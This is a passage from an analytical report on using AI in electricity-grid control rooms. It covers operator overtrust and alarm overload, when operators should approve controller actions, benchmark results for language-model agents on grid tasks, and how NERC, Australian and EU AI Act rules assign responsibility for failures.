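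Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. None was carrying more than its emergency rating. A neighbouring utility had phoned FirstEnergy at 2:32 about a brief trip on one of them. FirstEnergy's operators said they had seen nothing, and gave much the same answer when the utility called again at 3:19.

Automatic messages had alerted the company's computer staff to the server failures. The staff restarted the main server at 3:08 but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working. No operator told them that the screens were not updating until 3:42, 88 minutes after the alarms stopped. Most of the system was still collecting valid measurements, and operators could still control equipment through it. They could have watched the grid manually if they had known they needed to.

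NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in system operations includes a chapter on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. FirstEnergy's operators showed clear overtrust, meaning they relied on a tool more than its condition justified. They took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy and discounted phone calls that contradicted it. Operators can easily make the same mistake with a learned controller that is right for months at a time. Control rooms need an independent signal that the software is running, and at least one display that does not depend on it.

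Too many alarms can be as bad as none. At about 3 p.m. that day, software at MISO, which oversaw the region's grid, listed several hundred potential violations. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of 300 alarms would need 50 minutes. Software can group alarms that share a cause, but grouping them wrongly may hide an important one.

Automation also gives staff less practice. If a controller handles all but ten overloads a year and 20 operators share the rest, each operator will deal with one every two years on average. Simulator training and scheduled shifts of manual operation both help. The manual shifts are safest on quiet days, so operators practise for storms mainly in the simulator.

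Even a skilled operator may have too little time. Suppose it takes one minute to notice a failure, three to understand it, two to choose a response and two to carry it out. In the Texas emergency of 2021, that would have used eight of the nine minutes before power stations began to disconnect. A controller can save some of this time by handing over to the operator before it reaches its limits and briefly reporting its last action and which lines or batteries need attention.

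### Who should have the final say

Many engineers want AI to advise operators and leave decisions to them. ERCOT describes machine learning in real-time operations as decision support, and *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) calls for rigorous testing and human oversight. Operators can use information that the software lacks, such as a phone call from a power station, and they remain responsible for the result.

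Requiring an operator to approve each reserve response would make the grid less safe, because some responses must happen too fast for people. The fastest reserve Hornsdale sold had to respond within six seconds. On a grid at ERCOT's critical inertia level, losing 1,000 MW would lower frequency by nearly 2 Hz in that time if nothing responded.

Human approval is too slow for actions needed within seconds, and grids have long relied on relays and governors that act without it. People still choose the settings in advance, review the results and decide whether to leave the equipment switched on. When there are tens of minutes to decide, operators should have the final say, because the delay does little harm and they may spot an error.

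The difficult cases lie between those extremes. If a controller makes 20 proposals every five minutes, an operator has 15 seconds for each, which is too little time to check it properly. Requiring approval then adds delay without much protection. The controller could instead be allowed to act unless the operator objects within, say, one minute.

Whether that is wise depends on how often the controller is wrong. Let p be the probability that a proposal is wrong, H the harm from carrying out a wrong one and I the harm from failing to carry out a right one. If the operator has no time to respond, acting is better when

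pH < (1 − p)I

If a wrong action does ten times as much harm as inaction, the controller should act by default only if the probability that its action is wrong is below 9 percent. A controller might meet that standard on ordinary days and miss it in a storm. The default may therefore need to change with conditions, and a controller in unfamiliar conditions should do less on its own. For actions that are both urgent and risky, engineers should prepare a fixed rule.

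### Language models in control rooms

Interest in language-model assistants stems partly from alarm overload and lack of time. Choi and colleagues estimate that about 140 US transmission control centres, including backups, process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. They suggest that generative AI could help staff connect alarms with possible actions. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US energy department is funding AI tools to support operators in real time.

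Many current designs are agents, in which a language model can run other software, such as a grid simulator, and use the results to choose its next step. Their success varies greatly with the model. *Grid-Agent* (2025) tested six models on correcting violations of operating limits in simulated networks. The best succeeded 100 percent of the time, while two smaller models succeeded 44 and 63 percent of the time.

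A harder test covered the simultaneous loss of two lines or transformers, which goes beyond what the N−1 rule usually requires. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 most severe of 1,035 double outages on a 39-node grid, but let each agent simulate only 80. The table shows the average share of the 20 that each method found and reported.

| Method | Share found and reported |
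|---|---|
| Simple rule: check pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |

The simple rule was available to the agents as a tool, so GPT-5.5 could have matched its performance by using it throughout. GPT-5.5's results varied widely among the eight versions of the test. Command-R found 13 percent of the worst outages but usually failed to submit a report, so it would be of little use to an operator. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for that too. The simulation left out voltage, so it was easier than a real security study.

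*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 questions about equipment records, with a limit of five minutes and 50 tool calls per question. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged 74.2 percent fully correct answers across three types of task. It scored 85 percent when tracing how a device changed after an inspection, 88.9 percent when reassessing a past fault, and 48.7 percent when comparing several devices. Most of the other models scored close to zero on the comparisons.

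On those comparisons, GPT-5.6-Sol got 74 percent of the individual parts of its answers right. An operator could therefore receive an answer that was mostly right but wrong on a point that mattered. Models sometimes failed even when they found the relevant records. Kimi-K3 retrieved about two-thirds of the evidence it needed for the comparisons but answered only 2.7 percent of them fully correctly. The data were synthetic, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a measure of accuracy at any particular utility. Newer models may also do better.

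AI agents perform better when conventional software does the calculations. In the power-flow and vehicle-charging studies in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), agents connected to a solver preserved its numbers in every case, and the serious failures occurred only when language models worked without one. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports 93.7 percent task success for an assistant that uses a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid.

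An assistant that handles 94 percent of requests correctly would make two or three mistakes in 40 requests on a busy night. That may be acceptable for finding a procedure or drafting a log entry, where staff can check the answer against the original. The evidence favours conventional calculations for choosing which lines to switch or whom to disconnect, with the language model used to explain the result. The control room must also be able to work without the assistant. A storm can cut off an assistant that runs on a remote server, so staff need emergency procedures they can read without it.

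## Standards, law and responsibility for failures

Tests, spare parts and manual training cost money every year, while the failures they prevent may be years apart. Whether an owner pays for them depends partly on who is held responsible when the asset fails. Most of the relevant law consists of outcome rules, which require a plant to deliver what its owner sold, whether a neural network, a fixed formula or a human trader makes the decisions. A smaller, newer group of rules covers the AI itself, including how a supplier trains it, documents it and lets people oversee it.

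### North American standards and their gaps

Under a 2005 US law, NERC's reliability standards become mandatory once FERC approves them. The maximum penalty is more than $1 million a day for each violation. The standards apply whatever type of software an operator uses. For example, transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes and must have a monitor that warns staff when the alarm software fails, as it did at FirstEnergy in 2003. An operator that replaced its alarm program with a neural network would still need that monitor.

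These standards do not cover small assets. The traditional threshold for a battery, wind or solar site is 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 MW), connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC has since begun registering sites of 20 megavolt-amperes or more connected at 60 kilovolts or more, though with fewer duties. An optimiser, a firm that runs bidding software for battery owners, could control 100 batteries of 10 MW, as much capacity as a large power station, without any site reaching either threshold.

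The cybersecurity standards have a similar gap. They rank sites as high, medium or low impact, and a power station usually needs 1,500 MW at one location to rank as medium. Most batteries that the standards cover are therefore low impact. Owners of low-impact sites must be able to detect and cut off a vendor's remote access, but the standard on vetting suppliers applies only to medium- and high-impact sites.

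NERC also has no direct authority over a software vendor that neither owns nor operates grid equipment. It can penalise the owner, who then has to impose the duty on the vendor by contract.

Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency* describes a US executive order of August 26, 2026 that prepares to block some foreign-made batteries, inverters and associated software from the bulk power system. The order would also let the energy secretary set conditions on updates to equipment already in service. The secretary has 120 days to write the rules. Manufacturers say the origin of software can be hard to determine. The order does not target equipment on local distribution networks, so many small batteries would again fall outside it.

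### How binding is a NERC alert?

NERC can also issue alerts, which put pressure on companies without creating a standard. Its May 2026 alert on data centres was at the highest level. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) required grid companies to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3. Companies had to answer 33 questions in the report, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

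NERC said it would not penalise companies that did not carry out the seven actions recommended in its alert. Its July statement that companies "must implement" the actions overstates the alert's legal force. The alert also went to grid planners and operators, who must themselves persuade data-centre owners to cooperate.

A company that does nothing still faces some legal risk. The alert does not excuse breaches of existing standards, and a claimant who obtained a company's answers after a blackout could use them to show that the company knew of the danger. FERC receives only anonymised results.

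In one of the actions, NERC asks planners to treat a change in a data centre's electrical settings as a possible reason to restudy its effect on the grid. A similar rule would be useful for batteries and might have prompted a check after the firmware update at Hornsdale.

Binding reliability standards for data centers and other large computational loads are now close. In July, FERC ordered NERC to write them (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*), and the first set passed its final industry ballot in October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives the threshold as 50 MW, connected at 100 kilovolts or more, which is higher than the 20 MW and 60 kilovolts in the registration criteria NERC was drafting in May. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load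 Reliability Requirements*).

### Australian penalties for undelivered reserve

Australia has an outcome rule that requires companies selling reserve to be able to deliver it when the system operator calls on them, whatever equipment they use. In 2023 the Federal Court ordered two subsidiaries of AGL, which ran the Bayswater and Loy Yang coal power stations, to pay A$6 million for breaking this rule between September 2018 and August 2020. The table gives the penalties that the Australian Energy Regulator listed when it announced the result.

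| Company | How long the breaches lasted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CS Energy (alleged breaches) | – | A$200,000 |
| Hornsdale Power Reserve | nearly four months | A$900,000 |
| AGL Macquarie (Bayswater) | almost two years | A$3.2 million |
| AGL Loy Yang | four or five months | A$2.8 million |

The court found that AGL's breaches came from "insufficient processes and practices and inadvertence". The regulator did not have to show that AGL meant to mislead anyone or that customers lost power. Justice Button reasoned that deterrence was more important because the missing reserve had raised the risk to the grid if frequency had been disturbed. She also considered the companies' size and finances, and that they had cooperated and admitted the breaches before the case began.

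Duration was only one factor in the size of the penalties. AGL Loy Yang paid roughly A$20,000 per day of breach and AGL Macquarie about A$4,500, so an owner would struggle to predict its own penalty from these cases.

AI was not the deciding issue in any of the cases. An owner whose learned controller failed to deliver reserve would still face the same rule, and blaming the model would be no better a defence than blaming a wrong firmware setting.

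### The EU AI Act

The EU regulates AI according to its intended use. The AI Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Suppliers of such systems will have to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs;
- design the system so that people can oversee and stop it;
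- make it accurate, robust and secure, including against corrupted training data.

The company using the system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty on training data is the most relevant to extreme events, but the Act does not specify how many storms the data must cover. It also lets suppliers of high-risk systems for electricity assess their own compliance, without approval from an outside body. A supplier could therefore decide that its data was representative enough because it included one three-day storm, and a regulator might not examine that decision until something went wrong.

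It is unclear which grid controllers count as safety components under the EU's 2024 AI Act. An explanatory recital describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A learned classifier that checks another controller's actions would probably qualify. Battery bidding software probably would not, because its purpose is to earn revenue, even though the same error could leave many batteries empty before a shortage.

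A grid cannot function without direct voltage control, so a literal reading of that passage could exclude the controller with the most authority. A regulator could reply that the Act's main definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. That seems the better reading, but a supplier would have grounds to dispute it. Control-room assistants may also be excluded, since the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision.

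These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for listed high-risk uses, 16 months later than originally planned. Legislators wanted technical standards to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

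The 2024 text also exempts systems in service before the start date unless their developers significantly change the design. If that exemption carries over to the new date, suppliers will have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to put off redesigns afterwards.

### Guidance and reporting

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in several other countries published guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. The guidance has four principles: understand AI and its risks, check that a particular use justifies the risks, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail.

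The agencies advise owners to ask vendors where their products contain AI and to secure the right to switch those features off. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the controls. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is not binding, but a court or an insurer could use it to judge whether an owner took reasonable care.

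New York's regulator has started by asking utilities where they use AI. On September 17, 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due in 60 days. Utilities must describe how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The order covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

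The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. Officials were concerned about privacy and models producing false information. Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service called AI in critical infrastructure a threat that had not existed a few years earlier.

An inventory could show that several utilities depend on the same vendor, which no single utility can see. It will show little about performance during storms unless the commission also asks for the errors and overrides that occurred in them. Arizona is at an earlier stage. Its inquiry will explore how AI could help utilities deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026).

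### Penalties afterwards or approval in advance

Texas battery owners made the case for outcome rules when they argued that existing penalties made minimum charge requirements unnecessary. The same argument applies to AI. Owners know their equipment better than a regulator does, and under outcome rules they can install a security fix without waiting for permission. Outcome rules also covered failures at Hornsdale and AGL that a rule about AI would not have.

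Supporters of advance approval reply that penalties come too late and may be too small. The economist Steven Shavell set out the general problem in 1984: liability deters too little when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes, or is likely to escape a claim. Suppose an owner knowingly sells reserve that its battery cannot deliver. If G is the payment for the missing reserve, F the penalty and q the probability of getting caught, the owner loses money only when

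q(G + F) > G

Based on the Hornsdale figures of A$3.4 million repaid and a A$0.9 million penalty, a company that deliberately sold services it could not deliver would profit on average unless its chance of being caught exceeded 79 percent. A court would probably fine deliberate conduct more heavily, but detection is a weakness because a shortfall like Hornsdale's can go unnoticed for months.

The same figures support outcome rules for accidental failures. An owner with a 10 percent chance of losing A$4.3 million should be willing to spend up to A$430,000 to prevent the loss, which would pay for a good deal of monitoring.

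Penalties look small compared with the harm from a blackout. If lost electricity is valued at the $9,000 per MWh that Texas used in 2021, disconnecting 20,000 MW costs customers $180 million an hour. Many batteries belong to companies that own nothing else, so a court could not collect that much from them.

Advance approval has weaknesses too. At Hornsdale, a single approval at the start would not have covered the later firmware update, but requiring approval for every update would delay urgent fixes. Regulators also cannot use testing to rule out failures too rare to appear in a practical trial.

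Penalties are probably enough for a 10 MW battery, because the grid can absorb its failure and its owner can pay. They are not enough for software that controls 1,000 MW or switches transmission lines. The system operator should see test results for such software before it takes control and again after major updates. Urgent security fixes can be installed first, but should be tested as soon as possible afterward. The threshold for requiring these tests should depend on the total capacity that one program controls, because a threshold applied site by site would miss a fleet of 100 small batteries run by the same program.

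### When the owner, optimiser and supplier are different firms

The system operator normally pursues the party registered in the market, even if someone else made the mistake. At Hornsdale, the owner paid the penalty although Tesla had installed the update. In Texas, each battery sells through a scheduling company that deals with ERCOT. This company can be the owner or a firm the owner hires. European reserve markets also allow an optimiser to be the registered seller, and it then faces the system operator's penalties directly.

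The registered firm can then try to recover its loss under its contracts, but suppliers often cap their liability. Suppose a supplier's faulty update costs an owner the A$4.3 million from the earlier example. The optimiser's contract with the owner caps the optimiser's liability at A$1 million, and the supplier's contract with the optimiser caps the supplier's at A$200,000. The owner bears A$3.3 million, the optimiser A$800,000 and the supplier less than 5 percent of the total, although the supplier was best placed to prevent the fault.

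Higher liability caps would help, but a small software firm may be unable to pay the damages. Owners can also require notice of every update, a delivery test after each one and access to the logs. Without logs, owners may be unable to prove whether the model, a sensor or their own instructions caused a failure. Contracts should define failure by what the battery delivered, because a learned controller can perform disastrously without any identifiable bug.

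Contracts work less well for common-cause failures. If one update stops 100 batteries of 10 MW, each with a different owner, each owner is responsible to the system operator for only 10 MW, and no one is responsible for the full loss of 1,000 MW. Registering the optimiser would give the system operator one firm to hold responsible for the whole fleet.

Under the AI Act, an optimiser that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the supplier's duties. Retraining a model could therefore make the optimiser legally responsible for documentation and testing that it had expected the original developer to handle.

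Customers who lose power have fewer options. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most lawsuits, and a Texas appeals court found that generators owed retail customers no duty to keep supplying power during the 2021 storm. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If high voltage destroyed a household's appliances, the household could claim against a software maker without proving negligence, but would still have to show that a defect caused the damage. The rules do not cover a factory's lost production.
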